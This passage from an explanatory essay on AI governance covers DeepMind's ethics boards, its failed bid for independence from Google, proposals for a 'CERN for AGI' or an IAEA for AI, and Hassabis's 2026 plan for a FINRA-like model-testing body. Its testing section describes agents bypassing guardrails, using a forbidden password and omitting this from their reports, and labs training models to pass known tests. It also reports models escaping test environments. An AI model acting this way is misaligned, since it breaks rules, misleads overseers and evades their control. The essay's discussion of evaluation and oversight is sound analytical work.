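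The council was due to meet four times that year. In an account that Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019) published, a would-be member recalled the plan for one meeting: the members would spend an entire day looking for weaknesses in a proposed policy on face recognition. The people she had talked to at Google seemed profoundly disturbed by what the technology could do. This was useful work on a real decision, and it never happened. Google had appointed the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and campaigners objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Several members left, and Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, as Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported. (Piper gives it eight members and Suleyman nine, perhaps because they counted at different points.)

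Suleyman blames the campaign for the council's collapse. He has a point, since the campaigners ended the only outside scrutiny on offer and got nothing in its place. But Google could abolish the council in a week, so it would have been little help in a serious dispute with Google, whoever sat on it.

### The attempt to become a separate organisation

Meanwhile, from about 2015, the founders negotiated for something more ambitious, a new legal form that would give DeepMind more independence from Google. Most of what is publicly known about these talks comes from a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson in May 2021, after they had failed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes her report, in which people familiar with the plans said the founders reasoned that a single corporate entity shouldn't control artificial intelligence as powerful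 as the kind they were researching.

DeepMind considered a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* describes another version, a "global interest company", with independent trustees in addition to the directors who ran the business.

These plans would have restrained Google to different degrees. In a partial spin-out, Google keeps some of the shares, and its control depends on how many votes come with them. If it kept 60% of the votes, it could still choose the directors, and DeepMind would be independent mainly in name. If DeepMind became a nonprofit, Google might have no shares at all. Many British nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders, and the members appoint the directors. Google could still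 pay for the research and buy a licence to use the results, but it could not simply order DeepMind to hand over an AGI. Trustees fall somewhere in between. They could be very powerful if they could veto a release and Google could not dismiss them, but otherwise they would have little real power.

DeepMind failed to win more independence from Google. On a video call in April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Google refused because of the money it had put into DeepMind, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article from The Verge.

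Google had put a lot of money into DeepMind. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282m in 2017, spent £200m on staff alone, and billed other Alphabet companies only £54m for its services. From Google's side, the founders were asking it to pay for the laboratory and then give up control of the most valuable thing the laboratory might ever make, so its refusal isn't surprising. However, the founders had told Google before the acquisition that they wanted this kind of protection, so Google could hardly claim the request was new.

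The failed talks also cast some doubt on Hodson's account. If a contract already gave DeepMind solid legal control of AGI, it's odd that the founders spent years looking for another way to get it. Perhaps the contract was weaker than his source believed, or it protected only the finished AGI and left Google free to direct the work leading up to it. Either way, a board made up mostly of Google executives is hard to reconcile with one that protected DeepMind from Google. It's unclear what became of the Review Agreement or whether the new board replaced the old one.

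The founders had bargaining power in these years, though it had no legal basis. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google wouldn't have wanted them to leave for Facebook or Apple. Successes such as AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go, brought Google good publicity when the company needed it. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive at the time, was sympathetic.

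Hassabis couldn't easily use much of this. He could threaten to leave with his researchers, but leaving would have meant giving up the computers they needed for AGI. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payout from the sale. Page stopped running Alphabet at the end of 2019, and Suleyman, the founder who most wanted outside oversight, had left DeepMind by 2021.

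### The committees that remained

DeepMind continued to review its own decisions through the Institutional Review Committee, the internal body that had debated the Chinchilla research. Schuett writes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that the committee also oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold. Hassabis did not mention the committee in his anecdote about the 2021 meeting.

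The committee was given real decisions to consider, whereas no one can show that the Ethics Board was. But the executives who settled the committee's disagreements could presumably also have changed its membership or closed it.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the later arrangement. Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair a Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company calls its longstanding internal review group. It assesses research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles and advises the teams involved. Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council. Such councils can catch many problems because their members know the systems and can ask awkward questions early, while designs are still easy to change.

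Google's internal reviewers can't restrain the company that employs them in the way DeepMind's founders had wanted. If Google's leaders dislike the result of a review, they can also change the principles behind it, as they did in 2025 with the principles on weapons.

### Did Google break a promise?

Tallinn says that Google promised DeepMind a neutral board, and that this promise helped it acquire the company. Seven years later, DeepMind's board was made up mostly of Google executives, so it was not neutral in the ordinary sense. If Hodson's sources are right, Google had also signed a contract giving the founders a share of control over AGI. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Google's later military work also broke the terms of the sale.

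Tallinn's knowledge was second-hand, however, and he says the board's job was to "oversee and consult", which could mean no more than giving advice. Companies may also change a contract if both sides agree. Hassabis announced the new board to his staff and stayed on as chief executive for another five years. He may have felt that he had no choice, or decided that good relations with Google mattered more than a clause about AGI, which did not exist. Without the text of the agreement, nobody outside can say that Google breached it.

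On the other reading, the founders could never have had the power they wanted. DeepMind was a British company with a single shareholder. The Companies Act requires directors to promote the success of their company for the benefit of its shareholders, while taking account of its staff, customers and others. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement from Alphabet's filings, the directors affirm that they have acted in good faith to promote the company's long-term success. This duty leaves some room for caution about AGI, but a sole shareholder can dismiss the directors.

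If Google had demanded an AGI in breach of the Review Agreement and DeepMind's directors had gone to court to stop it, Google could have appointed new directors, who could then have dropped the case. Google might not even have needed to replace them, because DeepMind relied on it for money and computers and would have had little control over an AGI it couldn't run without them.

This is a strong argument against the design Hodson describes, a contract between a subsidiary and its own parent. It's a weaker argument against the whole idea, because Google could have made the agreement with somebody it didn't own. An outside trust with its own money and lawyers could have held a veto and sued to enforce it, and Google could not have sacked the trustees. Companies do sometimes accept limits on their own power. Schuett points out that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content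 on Facebook and Instagram, whereas Microsoft's AI ethics committee advises its leaders. But losing an argument about a Facebook post matters much less to Meta than losing control of an AGI would matter to Google.

DeepMind did depend on Google, but that doesn't entirely excuse Google. The founders seem to have sold their company partly in return for a promise they had no reliable way to enforce, and when they asked for a structure that might have enforced it, Google said no. Suleyman, who spent much of his ten years at DeepMind trying to get outside oversight, said, "Naturally, power doesn't want that." He also describes Google as fairly well-intentioned. He may be right on both points, since a well-intentioned company can still prefer to make its own decisions.

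### Trustees, but not the public

The founders wanted someone other than Google to have a say over AGI, but not necessarily the public. An Ethics Board with three founders on it would have moved power from one small group of technologists to another, and the companies kept the members' names secret. Hodson's article was the first public report of the Review Agreement, so for five years people could not have debated who should control DeepMind's AGI, because they didn't know there was an agreement about it.

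The independent trustees would have been an improvement because they would not have depended on Google for their salaries and could have refused a release that would make Google money but put everyone else at risk. Trustees can also study secret technical evidence and decide quickly, which a public debate can't do. But they need instructions, and whoever writes those has a lot of influence over what they can object to. For example, trustees told to prevent catastrophes might have no grounds to object to an AGI that worked perfectly and put half of a country's office workers out of a job.

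The health panel came closer to involving the public, since its members were publicly known and could speak freely, but Suleyman, rather than patients, chose them. Google chose the members of the 2019 council. Outsiders affected that council more than any of the other schemes, because their protests led Google to shut it down.

If DeepMind had become a nonprofit, it could have given the public a formal role by letting parliaments, patient groups or a randomly selected panel of citizens nominate some of its members, who would have voted on its leadership. Nobody has reported that the founders proposed this.

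## What is a "CERN for AGI", and could it work?

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control over AGI through private agreements. In public, Hassabis has favoured an international project in which leading scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. He calls it a "CERN for AGI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He has described it many times, usually in a sentence or two, and the details change. Other people have written fuller designs, which differ so much that two governments could both support a CERN for AGI while one meant a safety institute and the other a ban on everyone else's research.

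### Hassabis's versions

In *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, Milmo (2023) interviewed Hassabis a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Hassabis wanted governments to build up oversight in stages, starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research and report on it to governments. He told The Guardian he hoped to see "a Cern for AI safety" later, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI projects.

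The CERN in this version would research safety. Companies could keep building AGI themselves, and none of the three bodies would decide what people should use it for. The first stage has more or less happened since. In January 2025 a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an International AI Safety Report backed by some 30 countries, and the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI later that year.

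Hassabis also described a more ambitious version, in which scientists would build AGI together as well as study its safety. According to the listener's notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he said in an episode recorded when Gemini was about a year old that a CERN for AI was still the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. He didn't want the result to be a single system for the whole world, though. The joint project would get everyone through the dangerous period, and once researchers had found architectures they could prove safe, different countries and people could have their own AGIs. The plan depends on proofs of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce.

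In 2025 he talked more about how hard this would be. At the Paris AI summit in February, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, he said that rules had to be international or nations would compete. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported that he had no specific plan for achieving this beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025) reported that in June, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he called cooperation necessary but "difficult" in the current geopolitical climate.

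His remarks about the climate that spring make his hope for cooperation on AI look a little strange. He told Perrigo that he didn't think countries would act together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference to climate change, and that better technology would have to solve it. Countries have had decades to cooperate on the climate, and by his forecasts they have only a few years to cooperate on AGI. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), he answered that safe AI is in everyone's self-interest, which is also true of a stable climate.

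The best-known version comes from an interview Demis Hassabis gave to Emily Chang of Bloomberg at Bloomberg House in Davos in January 2026 (*Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*). *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Chang asked whether he would support a pause if all the other companies agreed to one, and he said he thought he would. He then described what he called his dream, which was the same scientific collaboration on the final steps, but with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to work out what people want from the technology.

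By June he was saying it should have happened. In the conversation at Stanford that McDowell published, he said he would ideally have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", where the best minds criticised each other's ideas, and accepted a delay of perhaps ten years. He blamed chatbots for the change. Language models worked far better than he had expected, which made AI a commercial technology that companies could scale up with money and engineering.

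### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954, and it now has about two dozen members. Each sends delegates to a council, which appoints the director-general, approves the research programme and sets the budget. Members contribute according to their national income, but each has one vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same voting power as Estonia. The treaty commits the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and it rules out work for military purposes.

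CERN employs only a small fraction of the people who use it. Most of the physicists work for universities around the world and use CERN's machines, in Geneva or remotely, because no university could afford its own. They are also organised to check each other's work. In 2012 two large teams, using separate detectors on the same accelerator, each announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in the 1960s.

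This last feature would be the easiest for an AGI project to copy. One team would train a model, and a second, with its own staff and leader, would try to show that it was unsafe. The second team would see the training data and the model's internal workings, which companies rarely show outsiders. This is close to what Hassabis means when he talks about the best minds criticising each other's ideas. It would also partly fix the weakness of DeepMind's internal committees, since the critics would answer to a council of governments rather than to executives with a product to sell.

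The council is harder to copy. Suppose an AGI project has twenty members and the United States supplies half the money and most of the chips. Under CERN's rule it has one vote in twenty, and eleven smaller countries could decide to release a system that Washington considered dangerous. No American government would accept that. If votes were proportional to contributions, the United States could block anything, and the other nineteen would be paying for an American project. One compromise would require approval for a release from a majority of members who together contribute more than half the money. This gives the United States a veto over any release but doesn't let it release a system alone. It also makes withholding a system the default, which suits a cautious project as long as nobody outside it is racing to build AGI.

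A CERN for AGI couldn't be as open as CERN. It could publish its safety methods, but not its model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), because anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

### What it would cost

CERN's annual budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $1.6 billion. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). At the upper figure, the arithmetic is:

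$205 billion ÷ $1.6 billion ≈ 128

Alphabet would spend CERN's annual budget in less than three days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Alphabet's data centres also serve Search, YouTube and cloud customers, whereas CERN's budget includes salaries and electricity. But if only a fifth of Alphabet's spending went to developing frontier models, that would still be $41 billion, or about 26 times CERN's annual budget.

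Governments could pay for a joint project costing $200 billion a year if they thought AGI mattered to their security. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada have a combined national income of around $60 trillion a year, and the project would take a third of one per cent of that. Under CERN's formula Britain, with an income of about $4 trillion, would pay some $13 billion, which is a lot for a research project but much less than it spends on defence. Whether governments would trust each other enough to build a joint project is a much harder question.

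### How the IAEA works

Hassabis's third body would have a different job. CERN builds things, whereas the IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, mostly checks what others do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that have promised not to make nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If a country's figures don't match what the inspectors find, the agency asks for an explanation. When its 35-member board concludes that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

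The agency has no power to force a country to comply. In 1993 its board reported North Korea to the Security Council after the country refused inspectors access to two sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often point to this record of weak enforcement. Defenders can point out that only a handful of countries have the bomb, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s, though inspections are only part of the reason.

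For AGI, the inspectors would probably count chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of calculations, and the chips that do them sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and says that it ran them for 30 days at 40% of full speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the most it can have used is

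10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations.

That is about the amount at which EU law begins to presume that a model carries systemic risk. An inspector who can read the meters and the chips' logs can check the company's claim without seeing the model. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 300 days to do the same work, giving inspectors more time to find it.

Chips are a worse target for controls than plutonium for two reasons. A trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied onto a few disks, and it runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. The computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling, as DeepMind's own Chinchilla research helped to show. A limit that stops a dangerous model in 2027 might not stop it in 2029, so the agency would have to keep lowering the limit, each time against the wishes of companies that had planned to use more computing than the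 new limit allowed.

A bigger problem is that an AI agency with the nuclear treaty's inspection rules couldn't require full inspections in the countries most likely to build AGI. The treaty doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the full inspections it requires of everyone else, and two of those five, the United States and China, lead in AI.

### Designs that others have specified

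*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which has co-authors from DeepMind, divides the work among four institutions. One would be a scientific panel, like the IPCC. A second would set international standards and might monitor whether countries followed them, and a third would help poorer countries get access to the technology. The fourth, an "AI Safety Project", would resemble CERN and have its own computing power and engineers. Its researchers would get access to models through agreements with the companies that built them. Hassabis described a similar idea to the Guardian three months later. A drawback is that the project would hire many of its safety researchers away from the laboratories, where they can influence a model while it is still being designed.

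*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts the kind of moratorium this would require. The MAGIC proposal sets aside the important question of whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

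The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) combines a joint project with an inspectorate that has a way to enforce its rules. Only countries that accepted verifiable limits on how they use computing power could import large numbers of advanced chips. All frontier training would take place in one facility, which would share its models with the members under the inspectorate's supervision.

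The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed plan for a version that governments might soon fund. Its *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory that would try several research approaches to making AI trustworthy. The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that already exists in EU law. It also recommends tiers of membership, so that other countries could join later without immediately seeing the most sensitive technology. The centre estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

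| Design | Who belongs | Who gets the models | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | safety experts from governments, companies and civil society | its researchers study models that companies let them use | carry on as before |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | states that sign up to the ban | the consortium keeps them and members share the benefits | stop developing advanced AI but may build narrow systems |
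| Future of Life Institute | states that accept verified limits on computing | members, under the inspectorate's supervision | give up frontier training |
| CFG | EU countries first, then partners in tiers | depends on the tier | carry on as before |

Hassabis's Davos version fits somewhere between the first two rows. If the best minds take the final steps to AGI together, the leading laboratories can't also take them separately. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes this explicit in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants governments and companies to look seriously at merging the frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. It's hard to tell from Hassabis's remarks whether Google DeepMind would close, join as a partner or keep selling Gemini while its best researchers spent a decade on the joint project.

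### A discovery that is also a product and a weapon

Physicists can share their findings about the Higgs boson because nobody can sell the particle or use it as a weapon, so a country that reads CERN's papers doesn't make the other members poorer or less safe. AGI, by contrast, would be worth trillions of dollars, and a system that can design a vaccine could probably also design a pathogen or break into a power grid.

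This makes it very hard to keep CERN's rule against military work. Nobody can stop members' armies from using the model if members can take copies home, but without copies, members have paid billions for a system that somebody else controls. The project could instead keep the model and let members send it questions, with a log that all of them can read. A health ministry could then ask about vaccines, while the project could refuse a request to plan an attack. But a defence ministry could disguise a question about strengthening a pathogen as one about recognising a strengthened pathogen. It also wouldn't want its rivals to read its legitimate questions.

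*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a more hopeful reply. It points out that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, all involve cooperation between geopolitical rivals. CERN had agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, during the Cold War. Rockets and fusion have military uses too, but the partners still found parts of the work they could share.

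The same examples also give reasons for doubt. Russia's observer status at CERN ended in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. China never joined the International Space Station because the United States didn't want it there, so China built its own. If the American government won't share a space laboratory with China, it seems unlikely to share AGI. Hassabis called American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China "fine", although he told TIME that he wanted to avoid choices that led to antagonism.

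This objection is weakest against the safety project. An American company gains when a Chinese company learns how to stop its models from deceiving their operators, because a Chinese system that went wrong would also cause harm outside China. Self-interest is therefore reason enough for rivals to share some safety research. But if Legg is right that a safe system has to be very capable, they couldn't share all of it, because some of the best safety results would also help a rival build a stronger model.

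### One project and its power

A project that controlled the only AGI could become the most powerful organisation in history. Its members might use the system to dominate non-member countries, or its director might use it to get rid of the council. With several competing AGIs, each might at least restrain the others.

This objection applies most strongly to MAGIC, because its ban would remove every competitor. Hassabis's plan to give countries their own AGIs afterwards only partly addresses it. The people who are supposed to give up their monopoly would also decide when the technology was safe enough to share, and they could nearly always find a reason to delay.

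Supporters can reply that power would hardly be balanced without such a project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that corporate projects lose legitimacy beyond a certain stage because private actors make the decisions, and that a publicly funded project would have different incentives. Five companies, most of them in one American state, are a narrow group to entrust with AGI. If one of them pulls far enough ahead, the world will have a single project anyway, but with no treaty governing it.

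Unlike DeepMind under Google, a treaty organisation would also have no single shareholder who could replace its board. But its data centres would have to be somewhere, and the host government could send in soldiers to seize them. CERN's site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, and nobody has ever had a reason to seize it. An AGI project could require approval from several countries before anyone could run the full system, or put parts of the necessary hardware in different places. Both measures would slow the work, and neither would stop a determined enough host for ever.

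The objection doesn't apply to the European laboratory, which would only add one more developer, or to the safety project, which would have no AGI to misuse.

### Stolen weights

CERN welcomes visitors from all over the world, including thousands of researchers it doesn't employ. An AGI laboratory run like that would very quickly have its model weights stolen. Member countries' intelligence services would be tempted to plant staff there, and a thief would get the best model in existence rather than one company's attempt to build it.

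It doesn't follow that one project would be less secure than several. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to a thief in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

A single project could be four times as likely to suffer a theft as any one of the five companies, and the overall chance of a theft would still be slightly lower. It could also spend far more on guards, isolated computers and background checks, because it would have no customers waiting. But staff from twenty countries would be harder to vet than the staff of one company, and the comparison holds only if the five companies actually stop their own work. If two rivals stayed outside, the merged project would add a target without removing enough of the old ones.

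For this reason the objection is strongest against half-measures. MAGIC and the Future of Life Institute's design could overcome it by closing every other frontier laboratory, provided that they also gave up CERN's openness. The safety project could avoid holding weights if its researchers examined models on the companies' own computers, but a company could then see what the researchers were testing for.

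### Who would join?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no realistic version would be very useful. According to the essay, merging the leading laboratories would make people safer but is unrealistic, because their chief executives have too much ego and even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist being absorbed. Governments might realistically fund a new laboratory instead, but it would be two or three generations behind and would do little to restrain anyone else.

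The budget of the European plan supports the second half of this. At about $1.15 to the euro, €35 billion is around $40 billion. Spread over three years, that is about $13 billion a year, one fifteenth of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026. The laboratory could still do valuable research, particularly on questions that companies neglect because the answers aren't profitable. But unless the companies gave it access to their models, it would be studying weaker systems than the ones people were worried about.

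Laboratories might not join a proper merger even if they are all afraid of a catastrophe. At Stanford, Hassabis described the situation as a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two laboratories each have a new model and can either test it for a year or release it now. Each gains 3 if both test and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Whatever the other does, a laboratory gains one more by releasing. So both release and gain 2, although each would have gained 3 if both had tested.

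Inspection can change this. Suppose the laboratories promise to test, inspectors catch a laboratory that cheats with probability *q*, and the penalty is 3. The average penalty for releasing early is then 3*q*, and keeping the promise is the better choice once *q* is more than one third, so the inspectors don't have to be very good. But if the model is AGI, and the first laboratory to release it expects to gain 40 instead of 4, the penalty has to be greater than 37 even when inspectors catch every cheat, and no fine is likely to be that large. Each laboratory stands to gain more by leaving the agreement as AGI gets closer, which is when Hassabis wants them to join forces.

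Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, much as MAGIC would control advanced AI. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to do so first. Neither trusted the other to carry out its part later, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

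The LessWrong essay proposes a treaty that sets red lines for AI, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. It argues that the obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will rather than a lack of research, and that treaties often come before their technical details, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before the Montreal Protocol's limits on particular chemicals. There are some signs of support. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. The essay also says that at the India AI summit in early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined Hassabis in calling for an equivalent of the IAEA. But its quote from Hassabis is nearly identical to what he told the Guardian in 2023, so he may not have repeated the call in India.

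Hassabis said at Stanford that the leading scientists could not agree on a short list of checks for AI systems because the science isn't settled. That is a reason to think research matters more than the essay suggests. Inspectors can still count chips, which may be enough to enforce a ban or a limit on size, but they can't certify that a large model is safe until somebody knows what to measure. A safety project would therefore be useful to an inspectorate, and a treaty could create both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes several proposals for combining institutions in this way. Several overlapping bodies are probably more likely than a single one.

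States that want a joint project have some leverage over those that don't, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. If the United States and its allies sold them only to members, as the Future of Life Institute suggests, most countries would have a strong reason to join. This leverage doesn't work on the United States itself, and it weakens against China as Chinese firms get better at making their own chips.

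Governments would also have very little time. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European research laboratory in December 1949, and CERN was founded nearly five years later. The IAEA opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech. ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the reactor still isn't running. If governments began work on an AGI project at the end of 2026 and matched the IAEA, the fastest of the three, it would open in the middle of 2030. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI by the end of 2029. A project could start faster by taking over existing data centres and teams, but that would mean the merger, the version companies are least likely to accept.

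A safety project with a few willing governments and laboratories could start much sooner, and none of the four objections rules it out, but it would leave the same companies racing to build AGI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Hassabis was asking for a US-led body to test the most advanced models, which one government could begin alone.

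## What standards body did Hassabis propose in 2026, and what came of it?

In June 2026, with no standards body to handle worrying models, the American government put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch them off. Axios reported that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules. Hoping to avoid the same restrictions, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

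In his essay of 14 July, Hassabis proposed a permanent body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

The essay's main idea was already company policy, though Axios called the essay a personal manifesto. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modeled partly on FINRA. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he had proposed something similar in April.

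### One model's path through the scheme

Under Hassabis's proposal, a laboratory would test a new model on benchmarks chosen by the standards body before releasing it. If the model scored above the thresholds, it would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would then encourage the laboratory to publish technical details, secure its computers, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

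Hassabis writes that laboratories would share models "up to 30 days before release", which sets a maximum but no minimum. A laboratory could therefore comply by sharing its model on a Friday and releasing it on Monday, though he presumably wants the testers to have the full 30 days.

They would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to measure how much the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. If the model was an agent, they would also look for attempts to bypass its guardrails and for signs of deception. For example, they might ask it to fix a program, leave a password where it could find it, and tell it not to use the password. If the agent used the password anyway, it would have broken a rule, and if it left this out of its report, it would also have deceived them. Hassabis also wants them to check that people can read a model's written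 reasoning and that the images it makes carry a digital watermark.

At first the body would write these tests in consultation with the laboratories. But a laboratory that knows the 500 dangerous requests on a test, for example, can train its model to refuse them. The model might then refuse 99% of those requests but only 80% of similar ones it has never seen, and only a test hidden from the laboratory would reveal the difference. Hassabis therefore wants the body to eventually develop its own hidden tests and revise them, perhaps every quarter. To keep the tests hidden, the body would probably have to run the models on its own computers, and a building that held every laboratory's unreleased models would be a major target for spies.

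If the testers found that the model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, they could tell the laboratory, but in this first, voluntary stage they couldn't stop the release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, and laboratories would work with the body to repair critical weaknesses found later. Neither DeepMind's ethics boards nor Google's outside council is known to have had the power to keep a Google product off the market. Hassabis was asking for a real constraint on his own company, because this body would have that power once the tests became mandatory.

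However, the check comes late. The models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 hadn't yet been released, and a test in the last month before release wouldn't have prevented the escapes. The check also wouldn't cover a model that a laboratory never sells but uses to build the next one. Thomas's version would close most of this gap. It would also require safety tests for models that developers use only internally, and its auditors would examine how developers chose their data and trained their systems.

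Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide this, or what would happen to a lab that didn't slow down.

### How FINRA works

Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join FINRA. These firms fund FINRA, which writes their rules and inspects their books. It can fine a firm, bar an individual broker from the industry, or expel a firm, which usually puts that firm out of business. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, asks whether a bar amounts to professional "capital punishment" and finds that FINRA has favoured bars in cases of open dishonesty and harm to investors.

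If a broker moves a client's savings into his own account, FINRA's examiners can discover the transfer and bring a case against him. After a hearing, FINRA bars him. He can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to them, delete them or enforce the law itself. FINRA's board has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from within it.

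The SEC did not always keep such a close watch. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that in 1934 Congress gave the stock exchanges a lot of freedom to govern themselves. As SEC chairman later in the 1930s, William O. Douglas said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The exchanges' self-policing fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over them. The courts have also pushed toward more SEC oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

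This history matters for AI because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to a private organisation. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions off the market would need a government agency above it, with appeals and proper procedures. But appeals take time, and supporters want a private body largely because it would be quicker than the government. If a laboratory appealed to the body's board, then the supervising agency, then a court, and each took two months, the case would last half a year, and by then the laboratory might have trained a better model. The Cato essay recommends fixed deadlines for the agency's review, and a law that settles in advance whether a company may release a model, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal. It also recommends that the government keep the power to block a release and that several specialised private bodies do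 the testing.

### What the AI version lacks

Without a new law, nobody would have to join the AI body, pay for it or obey it. Thomas thinks Congress has to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. It also has to give the laboratories an exception from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so they can coordinate on safety.

He suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models that didn't meet its standards. This would give the body some influence, since government contracts are valuable, but a laboratory willing to lose them could still ignore it.

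The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would have changed less than it seems. In June the president had already ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Hassabis's plan added an organisation that could pay for scarce experts and a route to making the tests compulsory.

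The body would also need a supervisor. Days after the essay appeared, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but has no particular expertise in biology or hacking. Thomas would rather build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models. He argues that a private board would be better protected from politics than any independent agency, since the president can now dismiss the heads of those agencies.

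### Who would control the testers?

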